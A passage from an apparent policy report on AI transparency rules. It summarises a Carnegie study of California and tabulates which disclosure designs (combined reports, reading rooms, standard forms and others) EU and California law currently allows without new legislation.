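*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of California, also focuses on what governments know. Singer and colleagues recommend that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early choices, including how much detail frameworks include and how incident reports are sorted, to shape California's approach for years. One author now works at OES and another at Anthropic, so some of this advice may reach the people who write and receive the filings.

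### What current law allows

Regulators and companies could try several of these designs without a new law. The table gives the most likely reading of the current rules, some of which are untested.

| Design | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reports | The AI Office could probably publish one if readers could not trace the findings to a company | OES must publish one on incidents; a duty to cover internal-use risks needs legislation |
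| Delayed publication | Companies can agree to it; a duty to publish full Model Reports needs legislation | Companies can agree to it; a duty to publish confidential filings needs legislation |
| Vetted access | Available under the DSA for very large online services; a right to AI Act filings needs legislation | A right to confidential filings needs legislation |
| Reading rooms | Companies can open their own; a right to read the AI Office's files needs legislation | Companies can open their own; a right to read OES files needs legislation |
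| Standard forms | The AI Office can publish a voluntary template | Companies can agree on one; a compulsory form needs legislation |
| Itemised changes | Companies can publish them now; a revised code could require them from signatories | Companies can publish them now; a duty needs legislation |

The EU code gives companies some encouragement to act voluntarily. Its signatories recognise the importance of working with the AI Office to promote collaboration between developers, researchers and regulators, which may involve agreements to share information. A company could cite this principle when opening a reading room, though it gives researchers no right to enter one.

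The AI Office could begin with a template for describing refusal training and a combined report based on the answers. California's lawmakers are already drafting bills to strengthen SB 53, so they could go further and include a standard form and a list of changes in those bills.
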